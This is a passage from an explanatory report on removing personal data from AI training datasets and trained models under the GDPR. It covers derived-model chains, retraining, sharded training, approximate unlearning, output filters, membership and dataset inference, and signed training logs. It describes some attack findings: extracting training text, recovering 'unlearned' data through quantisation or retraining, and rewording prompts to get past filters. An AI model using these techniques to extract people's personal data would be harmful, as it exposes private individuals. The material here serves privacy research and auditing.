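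The withdrawals did not stop researchers from using either dataset. Other people had made cleaned, relabelled or extended versions, which stayed online under different names. Models trained on the originals also remained available. A researcher who downloaded one of these versions or models might not have known that the original dataset had been withdrawn, or why. Peng and colleagues partly blamed the way the creators had withdrawn the data, without telling users clearly whether to stop using it.

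That was five years ago, and conferences now warn authors against withdrawn datasets. Commercial developers don't have to satisfy conference reviewers, however. *Copyright group takes down Dutch language AI dataset* (Dissent, 2024) reports that when BREIN took a large Dutch text dataset offline in 2024, its director told Reuters it was unclear whether or how widely AI companies had used it. BREIN then set out to identify the models involved, as MultiLingual's *Copyright Foundation Takes Down Unauthorized Dutch AI Training Dataset* reports, but it had to start from scratch because nobody had kept a list.

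### Models in the dark

The number of copies also grows when developers adapt each other's models. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for models built from an earlier model without enough transparency for others to trace them. If the earlier model contains personal data, each of these models may hold another copy of that data.

Suppose a university laboratory includes the broker's profile of Odile in a dataset. A company trains a model on the dataset, a second company adapts the model for customer service, and a clinic uses the result as a chatbot. The laboratory may know the first company, and the clinic knows its supplier, but the laboratory and the clinic have probably never heard of each other. Graßhoff and colleagues argue that participants in such chains rarely know anyone more than one step away. They base this on earlier research on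 algorithmic supply chains and did not trace any real chains themselves.

If Odile complains to the clinic, it may persuade its supplier to fix the chatbot while the models further up keep her data. If she complains to the laboratory, the models further down keep it. What the law then requires of a company whose model contains her data depends on how it distributes the model:

| How the company offers the model | What it must do after an erasure | Main difficulty |
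|---|---|---|
| As an online service | Update its own copy | Changing the model at all |
| To selected customers | Notify them under Article 19 and, in the CNIL's view, send an updated version | Sending very large files and getting customers to switch |
| As a public download | Take reasonable steps under Article 17 to inform others | It does not know who has it |

The CNIL advises requiring customers by contract, where necessary, to use only the new version. This is workable with ten customers, but not for a model like Meta's Llama, which people have downloaded over a billion times.

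Article 19 notices could in principle travel beyond the first recipient, because a recipient that erases the data must notify its own recipients. A request could therefore pass from the laboratory to the clinic even if no one knows the whole chain. But the request stops at the first company that has closed, lost its records, or decided that its model contains no personal data. If each of four companies had an 80% chance of passing the request on (an invented rate), all four would do so only 41% of the time.

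Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that published models could include an update mechanism like the one in ordinary software, but they see several obstacles. The files run to many gigabytes, nobody can force users to install an update, and the data may remain in models that others have already derived from the old version. An update can even create a new privacy risk, because someone with both versions can compare them to infer what the developer removed, and the old version of a public download will always be available somewhere.

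### Passing deletions downstream

The publisher of a dataset can do a good deal to make later deletions possible if it starts before the first download. The simplest measure is to log who takes a copy. Common Crawl lets anyone download its files without an account, so it could not notify its users individually. A publisher that asks for an email address can notify them, though addresses may stop working when people change jobs, and the log doesn't cover copies that users pass on.

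Attribution would make it easier to see which datasets and models contain Common Crawl's pages. Stefan Baack's 2024 report for the Mozilla Foundation, *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, recommended that Common Crawl require users to credit it. Skrenta told Reisner that he had read the report and did not plan to follow the advice. "We can't police that whole thing," he said. But the requirement would be useful even without policing, because many dataset builders would comply, and more than 50 datasets already derive from the archive.

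A stricter option is to keep the data on the publisher's server and let others read it through an API, an interface that software uses to request data. The publisher then has only one copy to correct, and a deletion applies to everyone from their next request. This suits a search tool or a small medical dataset, but is much less suitable for training on web-scale data, because a developer has to read everything and will want a local copy for speed. Closed access also makes outside scrutiny harder. Hong and colleagues could audit CommonPool only because anyone could download it.

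Licences can require users to apply deletions and to impose the same condition on anyone they share the data with. BigCode did this for The Stack, its dataset of source code. Before downloading it, users had to accept terms on Hugging Face that required them to update their copy to the latest version the project specified and to pass the terms on to others. This is probably the best model for other publishers, but it is hard to enforce. Jewitt and colleagues found that most Hugging Face datasets under popular permissive licences lacked even the licence text, so people are unlikely to respect a more demanding condition several copies later. A small research project is also unlikely to sue a company that ignores the terms.

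Whatever the licence, users need an easy way to apply deletions. Numbered versions let a developer record which data it trained on and check whether a later version has dropped anything. The publisher can also list deleted items as hashes of their URLs. A developer can then compute the same hashes for its own copy and delete the matches, while an outsider learns very little from the list. Someone who kept the old version can still work out which items people wanted removed, so the list shouldn't include reasons or names. The publisher also has to purge earlier versions from its hosting site. Hugging Face, for example, keeps a dataset's history by default, so an old version can remain available for download after a new one replaces it on the main page.

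Some developers lack the staff to follow such updates for every dataset they use. The Mozilla Foundation's report proposes dedicated intermediaries that would filter Common Crawl transparently and keep their versions up to date. Developers could then rely on one maintained copy, and people could send their deletion requests to the intermediary. The intermediary would need funding, and builders of derived datasets would still have to keep the URLs or identifiers to apply its deletions.

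These measures work best for data that has not yet been used to train a model. A developer that trained a model on the first version of The Stack can delete the opted-out files from its disks in minutes, but the model will already have learned from them.

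## Removing a person's data from a trained model

A developer that has deleted Odile's records from all its disks may still run a chatbot that can give out her old address. Whether the developer must act depends first on whether the model itself contains personal data. European regulators at first contradicted each other on this.

### Does a model contain personal data?

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), makes the fullest argument that a trained model does not contain personal data. Before training, software splits a name such as "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which refers to anyone. The model's parameters then capture how likely one token is to follow another in a given context. The authority argued that training turns individual texts into general patterns, so a model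 generates its answers instead of looking them up. It acknowledged that researchers had made models reproduce training data, but doubted that such attacks were a realistic way to identify people, since they take a lot of effort and may be illegal. On this view, Odile has rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself, and a company may use a model that someone else trained unlawfully.

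Five months later the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, disagreed. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A regulator should accept that a model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that the model would produce such data in answer to a query, whether or not the user wanted it. The test covers every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model fine-tuned to mimic one person's voice always fails it. For most other models, the regulator must decide case by case.

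The EDPB has the better argument about tokens. Individual letters don't identify anyone either, but a page that spells out Odile's address is personal data. Hamburg's point about effort is stronger than its point about tokens, and the EDPB's test accounts for it, because a model would count as anonymous if no realistic attack could extract personal data from it.

If a model holds personal data, the right to erasure can apply. If a developer trained the model unlawfully, regulators can also order it to erase part of the dataset. If that is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. They may consider the cost, the technical feasibility and whether the developer could retrain instead. The EDPB's consultation draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) treats limits on memorisation as a safeguard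 that can help a developer justify scraping.

Hamburg has since moved towards the EDPB's position. In May 2025 its commissioner appeared in a Cologne court, where a consumer organisation was trying to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. According to Pesch's *AI hot mess*, he abandoned his earlier view at the hearing. Pesch, a law professor, relies on two people who were there, one of them from the plaintiff's side. The authority's later casework is consistent with this account. In its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, HmbBfDI writes that it is still examining what a Hamburg hospital did to stop people extracting patients' data from a model that drafts doctors' letters. It adds that such measures are unnecessary only if the model proves to be anonymous.

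The courts have not settled the matter. The Cologne court let Meta go ahead on the ground of legitimate interest, and a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a second application in August 2025 because it saw no urgency. Neither case was about removing a person's data from a trained model.

Copyright courts have addressed more directly whether a model contains the works it was trained on. In July 2026 a Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno. It held that a model reproduces a song if its parameters fix the song in a form that technical means can make perceptible (Morrison Foerster, *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*). The court inferred memorisation from the outputs because the passages that matched the songs were too long to be coincidental. The High Court in London had earlier found that Stability AI's image generator stored none of Getty's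 pictures. But the High Court accepted that memorisation can occur, and Getty had not tried to prove it (Taylor Wessing, 2025), so the two rulings conflict less than they seem to.

The Suno judgment is not final, and an earlier Munich judgment against OpenAI is under appeal, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice may also leave the issue open in the pending Hungarian case. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the court on 3 November that the questions about training are hypothetical and therefore inadmissible.

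None of these rulings binds a data protection regulator. Still, if parameters can contain a song, they can presumably contain a sentence about Odile. That would be harder to prove, because a model is unlikely to reproduce a whole song by coincidence but might state by chance that a physiotherapist called Ferrand works in Lyon.

Before changing a model, the developer has to find out what it has retained about the person. Models are much more likely to memorise text that appears many times in the training data than text that appears once. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that the CNIL therefore wants developers to examine the model as well as the dataset. But the CNIL also thinks that developers generally can't identify a particular person in a model today, which gives them a reason to refuse requests. Graßhoff and colleagues call this a dangerous loophole if regulators interpret it broadly.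 The EDPB suggests a voluntary safeguard that would help. People could report what a model generated about them and how they got it to do so, and the developer could then reproduce the answer and try to remove it. They wouldn't need a provenance record to make such a report.

A developer that decides to act has four main options:

| Method | Cost | Guarantee | Forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | A whole training run | Exact, for the records it finds | Needed, but can be rough |
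| Training in shards | Part of a run, and a weaker model | Exact, for the records it finds | Needed, with each record's shard |
| Approximate unlearning | Usually small | None in practice for large models | Usually needed |
| Output filter | Very small | None, as the model is unchanged | Not needed |

### Retraining in batches

In full retraining, the developer deletes the records from its dataset and trains a new model from random starting parameters. Because training involves chance, two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. Researchers therefore call an unlearning method exact if it is just as likely to produce any given model as retraining without the records would be. Full retraining meets this definition automatically, but only for the records the developer found. It hardly matters if the developer also deletes some documents about other people who share Odile's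 name by mistake.

Retraining a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so retraining it would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour (both assumed figures), a run takes about 4.4 million chip-hours and costs nearly $9 million. A regulator is unlikely to demand that for one person. But if 3,000 people ask in the same quarter, one run can remove all their data for about $3,000 per person. Four runs a year would cost about $35 million, and the developer would also have to repeat the fine-tuning and safety tests.

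Lawyers disagree about whether a person can insist on retraining. Graßhoff and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that Article 17 supports such a demand because no other method has a proven guarantee, whereas the CNIL accepts that the cost can justify a refusal. Handling requests in batches also makes it hard to meet the GDPR's deadline of one to three months. A developer could use an output filter while people wait for the next retraining run.

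In practice, companies mostly apply objections to future training. HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) warned Facebook and Instagram users that an objection would not undo earlier training, since current technology could not remove the data's influence from a model. An objection also doesn't cover pictures of the user on other people's accounts, so if Odile's friend had posted the wedding photo on Instagram, the friend would have had to object. Apple lets people object to the crawling of specific URLs that contain their personal data, but may refuse if the information is about someone else. This would help Odile with her own site but not with the broker's profile.

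Waiting for the next model may not remove the data either, because developers often build several releases on the same pre-trained model, and a deletion takes effect only when they retrain that model. An attacker can also use the old version to help recover deleted text. Xiaoyu Wu and colleagues (2025) used a model from before an exact deletion to guide attacks on the model from after it, and in some tests this doubled their success at extracting the deleted text.

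### Training in shards

Retraining is cheaper if the developer prepares for deletions before it trains. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed the best-known way to do this in 2021. They called it SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". With 20 shards it works like this:

1. The developer divides the training data at random into 20 shards and trains a separate model on each.
2. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.
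3. When a user asks something, all 20 models answer and software combines the results, for instance by majority vote.
4. To delete a record, the developer returns to the copy saved just before that record's slice and retrains that one model from there.

The other 19 models never trained on the record, so the guarantee is as strong as with full retraining. Deleting one record takes at most a twentieth of the computation of a full run. If each shard has ten equal slices and the model trains on each slice once, the average is little more than half that. Bourtoule and colleagues measured smaller savings. Deletion was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of shopping records, 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers, and 1.36 times as fast on ImageNet, a large image collection.

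Much of the advantage disappears when a person has many records. Suppose there are S shards and software places k records at random. The chance that a given shard receives none of them is (1 − 1/S)^k, so the expected number of shards to retrain is S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^k). For 20 shards:

| Records to delete | Expected shards to retrain | Share of a full run, without slices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
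| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| Any number, all in one shard | 1 | 5% |

A developer would want the last row, but to get it, the developer has to know whose records they are before training. A company can do this with chat logs because they come with a user identifier. Odile's five items come from five websites, and even a perfect record of their addresses would not show that they concern the same woman. To group them, the developer would have to profile everyone in its dataset before anyone had made a request. Article 11 exempts the developer from this kind of extra identification.

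Some records also name several people. If the article about the car park names eight residents, it has to go in the same shard as all eight residents' other records. Those records may mention more people, so much of the town could end up in one shard.

Grouping each person's records helps less when requests arrive in batches. If 100 people ask in the same month, and each person's records are all in one randomly chosen shard, the formula gives an average of 19.9 shards out of 20 that need retraining. The developer would save almost nothing compared with full retraining, unless it had guessed which people were likely to ask and put their records in the same shards.

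A more basic obstacle for language models is that each of the 20 models learns from only a twentieth of the text, and every question has to go through all of them. No large developer is known to build its main chatbot this way.

FlexOlmo, which Weijia Shi and colleagues released in 2025, is similar to SISA but more practical. Several data owners each train their own module, and whoever runs the combined model can leave any module out. In tests on models with up to 37 billion parameters, adding the owners' modules improved results by 41% on average over a model trained on public data alone. A newspaper could withdraw its whole archive without retraining, but Odile could not withdraw one article because the module belongs to the newspaper.

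### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and adjusts its parameters. The simplest method reverses ordinary training by changing the parameters to make the model worse at predicting each record in the forget set. It usually trains the model on other text at the same time to protect its general ability. This takes a tiny fraction of the computation of a full training run, but nobody can prove that the resulting large language model resembles one trained without the records.

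The developer also has to decide when to stop. Stopping too early leaves some of the data's influence in the model, while continuing too long makes the model perform worse. Graßhoff and colleagues call this deterioration "catastrophic unlearning", in which performance can fall exponentially as the developer removes more data. They add that the damage may affect some groups of people more than others.

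Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that unlearning often hides information without removing it. After unlearning with methods that protect general ability, models retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average. When the researchers rounded the models' parameters to 4-bit precision, a routine step that lets a model run on cheaper hardware, the share rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the parameters so slightly that rounding largely cancelled the changes.

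Further training can have a similar effect. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, although the retraining gave them no information about the tested facts. Anyone who downloads an open model can try both techniques. A company that keeps its model on its own servers is less exposed, because outsiders cannot alter the parameters.

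A more precise forget set does not ensure that a model forgets the data in it. In Xue's test of OriginBlame, the model could still complete many of the answers it was supposed to forget.

Bruce Lee and colleagues (2025) got more durable results by adding a second stage. After unlearning the material, they partly scrambled the parameters of a copy of the model with random noise and trained the copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the copy resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method took 60% to 80% of the computation. If that ratio held for a model like Apertus, the cost would fall from nearly $9 million to between $5 million and $7 million. Thorough unlearning may therefore have to be done in batches too.

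Developers without provenance records can sometimes build a substitute forget set from a person's name. In a 2024 benchmark by Zhuoran Jin and colleagues, for example, researchers must make a model unlearn 200 famous people without being given the original training texts. One method is to have the model write about the person and then make it unlearn what it wrote. This is less promising for Odile, because a model that knows little about her will probably invent details, and the developer would then be removing those instead of real information about her.

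### Facts that other records repeat

Retraining, sharding and unlearning from a forget set all remove the influence of particular records, but Odile probably cares more about particular facts. Suppose the developer deletes her website, her forum posts, the newspaper article and the broker's profile, and retrains from scratch. Another resident's blog may still describe how "the physiotherapist on the square" led the campaign against the car park, and a directory may list Odile as the only physiotherapist there. The new model could combine the two. The deletion would still meet the definition of exact unlearning, because the model is exactly what it would have been without her records.

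One respondent to a German government consultation said that a developer can remove every official picture of Mickey Mouse, but copies and references will probably keep the concept in the model. Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, quote the remark in their summary of the consultation for Germany's federal data protection authority. Private individuals should be easier to remove because fewer pages mention them. But data brokers copy each other, so Odile's old address may be on a dozen sites she doesn't know about.

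The developer could widen the forget set to every page that states the fact. It would have to search the text of pages to find them, because a provenance record identifies a page's source but not the facts in it. It might also have to delete other people's writing, some of which it may lawfully keep, such as the post by the blogger, who has a right to discuss the car park.

### Output filters

An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it, and blocks or rewrites any name or fact that matches a list. Filtering uses negligible resources, and the developer needs only the words to block, not a forget set or provenance information. Bortnikov and Gosten report that in the German consultation, 76% of opinions on how to honour individuals' rights favoured filters and other measures outside the model's core training, while 4% considered unlearning usable. More than half of the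 30 responses came from business, so the result may partly reflect what is convenient for business. The summary also describes filtering as treating the symptom, though as the only practical option at present.

The Swiss National AI Institute promised an unusual way to handle deletion requests for Apertus, a model that anyone can download. According to the usage policy, quoted by a participant in *Apertus*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, the institute would regularly publish a file of hashes reflecting the deletion requests it had received. Users could apply the file as a filter, and the institute strongly advised them to download it every six months. According to the model's Hugging Face page, no filter was available yet when the model came out in September 2025. There seems to be no public evidence that one has appeared since, although two six-month intervals have passed.

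The policy does not specify what the institute would hash. In the simplest design, the user's software would hash every short run of words in an answer and remove any run whose hash was in the file. A hash of "Odile Ferrand" would then block her full name but not "Mme Ferrand" or "the physiotherapist on the square". Anyone with the file could also work out who had asked for deletion, because ten thousand first names and half a million surnames make five billion combinations, which a single graphics card can hash in seconds. A deliberately slow hash function would slow this search, but it would also slow the filter.

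The policy advises using the file but does not require it, and another participant in the forum thread pointed out that people who receive a redistributed copy under the model's open licence need not agree to the policy. The personal data remains in the parameters, and anyone who runs the model without the filter can still retrieve it.

Filters are more dependable on a company's own servers, but they can still block too much or too little. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Deliberately blocking a common name would affect everyone who has it. Blocking the name only when it appears with a second detail, such as an address, would spare most of them but miss answers that give the address alone.

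Small changes in wording can also defeat a filter. In 2022, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that stopped a model from reproducing any training text word for word, and found that slightly altered prompts still drew out the same content in a different style. Graßhoff and colleagues see filters mainly as an emergency measure for cases where every other measure would be disproportionate.

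For Odile, a filter on a popular chatbot might still be the most useful of the four methods, because within days it could stop millions of users from seeing her old address. The developer would have to keep her name and address on its list for as long as the filter ran.

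## Testing whether data was used when no records exist

Odile can read what a chatbot writes about her, but she can't see whether its developer trained on her website or deleted what it promised to delete. If the developer kept no records, or refuses to show them, her only evidence is the model itself. Researchers have developed tests for inferring what data a model was trained on from how it behaves. Odile could use one to check whether her website was used, and an auditor could use one to check whether the developer deleted data as promised.

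### How membership inference works

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular record, one record at a time. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tried it on models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where merely being in the data reveals something private.

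The simplest test uses the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) explains that training reduces the loss on the training texts, so a text with a low loss is more likely to be one of them. But some texts, such as standard cookie notices, are so easy to predict that they have a low loss in almost any model. Stronger tests therefore compare the model's loss on a text with the loss of reference models trained without it. If the model's loss is much lower, it may well have trained on the text.

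The tester then has to choose a threshold. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people ask whether their pages are in a model's training data, and 300 of them have pages in it. The test detects 20% of those 300 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 700.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In the data (300 people) | 60 | 240 |
| Not in the data (700 people) | 7 | 693 |

About nine in ten of the flags are correct, but the test misses 240 people who are in the data. A negative result is almost uninformative, because it lowers the probability that a person is in the data only from 30% to 26%. The flags also become unreliable if few people are in the data. If only two of the 1,000 were, the test would wrongly flag about ten people and would probably miss both of those two.

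### Results on language models

Large language models are difficult to test because they are often trained on each document only once, among billions of others. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million examples each. They used 128 of these models for each test.

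They measured success by AUC, the probability that the test gives a random training item a higher score than a random item from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. Under typical training conditions, the best AUC was 0.699, and the AUC for the largest model was 0.553. Of the 1,000 items that the test ranked highest for one model, 287 had not been in its training data. Training 128 reference models the size of Apertus would cost over a billion dollars, at the price estimated earlier for retraining it.

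Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tried the test under more favorable conditions. They matched documents into 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training for a version of OLMo with 1 billion parameters. The developer's own model was trained on the same data without the insertions, so it served as a nearly perfect reference model, which an outsider would not normally have.

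For documents that were new to the model and inserted once, the AUC was 0.767. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents that weren't inserted, the test detected 3.8% of the inserted ones, or 8.8% with a refined score. At a 3.8% detection rate, the test in the invented example would find 11 of the 300 people and still wrongly flag seven others.

When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of document, they detected 52% of posts from the question site StackExchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Detection of papers rose with repetition, from 6% for one copy to 41% for four and 79% for eight, though these figures are imprecise because each level had only about 100 pairs. Odile's forum posts may be easier to detect than a long article, and the broker's copying may also make her website's text easier to detect.

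A model may also forget text it was trained on. *Hubble* (2025) describes models trained with deliberately inserted text, including biographies. When the text appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised it. Larger datasets also weakened memorisation, while larger models memorised text after fewer repetitions. Today's leading models are far larger than those in these experiments and train on far more data, so tests on them could have higher or lower error rates.

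Even when a test correctly identifies a text as training data, a chatbot won't necessarily repeat it. Hayes and colleagues estimated that it would take about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of the 713 correctly identified items.

### Can a test prove that a developer used the data?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that ordinary membership inference cannot provide proof, however good the tests become. To show that a false accusation is unlikely, the accuser has to know how the same model would have behaved without the disputed text. Finding out would require retraining the model, and the accuser has neither the rest of the training data nor the money to do so.

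Testers often use newer texts for comparison, since a model cannot have trained on articles written after its data was collected. But newer articles also mention newer events, so a test may detect a text's age rather than whether the model trained on it. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) compared older and newer Wikipedia text, neither of which the model had trained on. A leading test still picked out the older text as training data, with an AUC of 0.7.

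Comparing a published text with unpublished alternatives has a different flaw, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A developer that removed every excerpt of her books from its training data might still include encyclopedia articles and fan sites about Harry Potter. The model would then assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, and the test would falsely indicate that the model had been trained on the books.

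A model that trained on the broker's profile but never on Odile's website would also predict her sentences well. This matters less to her than it would to a novelist, because her personal data is in the training data either way. But if the developer had deleted her website and missed the broker's copy, a test could not show which page the model had learned from.

She doesn't need proof to ask the developer, under Article 15 of the GDPR, whether it used her data. A test becomes useful if she doubts the answer, and by then the developer has a strong incentive to dispute the test's error rate. Zhang and colleagues accept it as stronger evidence if a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long, distinctive passage, because this is very unlikely to happen by coincidence. But models probably memorise few private individuals' pages that well.

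### Testing many items together

Dataset inference asks whether a developer used a whole collection, such as one author's blog. Training shifts the scores of most documents slightly, and random variation hides the shift in any single document but largely cancels out over many. Maini and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The author supplies published texts and similar texts that the developer cannot have seen, such as drafts.
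2. The tester runs several membership tests on half of each set and learns which scores best separate the two sets.
3. The tester combines those scores for the other half and checks whether the difference is too large to be chance.

With 1,000 passages, the method distinguished training text from unseen text in every part of the Pile, a public dataset, without a false positive. Banaei and colleagues needed much less text under their near-ideal conditions. The table's last column gives the number of matched pairs needed to detect a collection four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false positive.

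| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| The same run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |
| A run on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The published model from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |

Poorly matched comparison texts can produce false positives, and adding more documents doesn't help. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted into the training data with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Even texts by the same person can differ too much for a reliable comparison. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled a single blogger's posts at random and held some back for comparison. Dataset inference still wrongly identified posts as training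 data when the model had not been trained on them.

Zhao and colleagues suggest generating the comparison texts with a language model and correcting for the differences this introduces. This method worked in their own tests but not on smaller collections. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested it with 2,000 documents per set, and it was correct in 12 of 32 cases, fewer than the 16 expected by chance. The original method, which uses real unseen texts, was correct in 28. Across 25 models and three detection methods, only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical detection cannot yet replace transparent provenance.

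Dataset inference might work for a novelist with many unpublished drafts, but Odile has a handful of published pages and no unpublished ones. The developer's filters may also have dropped some of her pages, and *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) excludes cases where a developer used less than half of a collection. Most of these tests also need the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which many chatbots don't reveal. Maini and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, could obtain them. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) reports good results from the model's text output alone, again for whole datasets.

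### Markers planted before collection

People can avoid the comparison problem by preparing before a crawler copies their data. Suppose Odile writes 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in her website's code. If she accuses a developer only when its model ranks her string among the ten most predictable of the 1,000, her chance of accusing a developer that didn't use her data is at most 1%. She can work this out without retraining a model, because she picked the string at random and nobody else had any reason to copy it.

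The model still has to memorise the marker. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, hid random sequences in books used to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. They could not detect sequences repeated 100 times. Sequences of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.748, but the repeats add 100,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in the experiment. Odile's website is too small for that many copies, and deduplication might remove exact repeats anyway. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore proposes using slightly different versions of each sequence. Larger models may need fewer copies. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, could detect random-looking strings that had occurred at least 90 times in the training data of BLOOM,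 a model with 176 billion parameters.

*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) instead spreads the marker over a whole collection. A language model rewrites each document several times, each time with a different secret key that slightly favours certain words. The author publishes one version and keeps the others private. If the published versions are consistently more predictable to a model than the private ones, the model has probably trained on them. Rastogi and colleagues inserted four marked sets of test questions, once each, into 6.7 billion tokens of training text, with each set making up less than 0.001% of the total. They detected all four, and the probability of getting such a result by chance alone was less than one in a thousand. Ordinary membership tests did no better than guessing.

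However, the author has to accept a machine-written version of every page. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) leaves the visible text unchanged but needs tens of marked documents. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) and *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) need only the model's output, but both demonstrate detection after fine-tuning, where marked text makes up a much larger share of the data than it would in a web-scale dataset.

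These methods suit publishers much better than private individuals. Odile can't plant anything in the newspaper's article or the broker's profile, and it is too late to mark pages that a crawler has already copied.

### Tracing an output back to training records

Training-data attribution estimates which training records contributed most to a model's output. For each record, software computes a gradient, the direction in which training on that record would change the model's parameters, and compares it with the gradient for the output. Records that would make the model more likely to produce the output get high scores.

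This requires the model's parameters and all of its training data, so only the developer or an auditor with full access can do it. According to *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026), the usual tools need one or two extra passes over the training set. For a model trained on its data once, each pass could take about as much computation as the original training. The paper's method instead saves compressed gradients during training, which added 2.6% to fine-tuning time for a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. Nautival did not test it on full pre-training.

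The scores are also only estimates. On a small model, Traceprop's scores correlated fairly well with the effects of retraining without certain records (0.64, where 1 is perfect). On a larger model with 160 million parameters, Nautival could not distinguish any method's scores from noise. Attribution was no better than simpler methods at finding deliberately planted or mislabelled records.

Forget-set identification uses similar gradients to choose what to delete. As Xue explains, the developer supplies examples of behaviour that should change and behaviour that should stay the same, and software looks for the records whose removal would best achieve both. Because the method selects records by their effect on behaviour, it cannot find everything by a certain author, and is better suited to complaints about a particular output. If a chatbot gives out Odile's old address, the method might find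 pages that contributed to the answer, including some that she has never seen. But a developer that still has the training text can search it for the address far more easily.

### What could an auditor check?

After a deletion, an auditor would want to confirm that the data no longer influences the model. In the invented example, a membership test would fail to detect 240 of the 300 people even if the developer had deleted nothing, so a negative result for one person is very weak evidence that the deletion worked.

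Testing a large batch of deletions together would be more informative if the auditor had a good reference model and matched documents that the developer never used. The auditor could then detect a developer that had ignored every request, but not one that had missed a few. If the developer had skipped one deletion in 20, the average effect would be a twentieth as large, and the auditor would need about 400 times as many pairs of documents, or roughly 5,000 instead of 13.

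A signed training log would give more direct evidence. As the training software reads each record, it stores the record's hash and position. At regular intervals it combines the new hashes into a single hash, which the developer signs and deposits with an outside organisation. If anyone later changed an entry, the combined hash would no longer match the deposited one. An auditor could look up Odile's records in the log to see whether the developer had used them in a given training run, and the result would have no statistical error rate.

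A developer could write a convincing log after a dispute had begun, so it matters when the log was made. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers how a model's owner might answer a claim based on membership inference. A log deposited before anyone complained would help an honest developer answer such a claim. OriginBlame already keeps a timestamped log of withdrawals and deletions, but Xue leaves out individual training records to limit the log's size.

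A signature shows that nobody has changed the log, but the log could still be incomplete. An auditor could repeat a short stretch of training from a saved copy of the model and check whether the logged data leads to the next saved copy. This is feasible when a developer provides everything needed, as Banaei and colleagues showed by reconstructing OLMo's data order and repeating a whole stage of its training. But the check might not detect a few missing records, because they might alter the model less than a change of hardware would. Looking up the hashes of Odile's pages would not find the broker's copy either.

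Nobody seems to have tested signed logs on real deletion requests. They would probably work best combined with dataset inference, which could reveal that the developer had left a large collection, such as a newspaper's archive, out of the log. Neither method would reveal that the developer had left out Odile's five pages.
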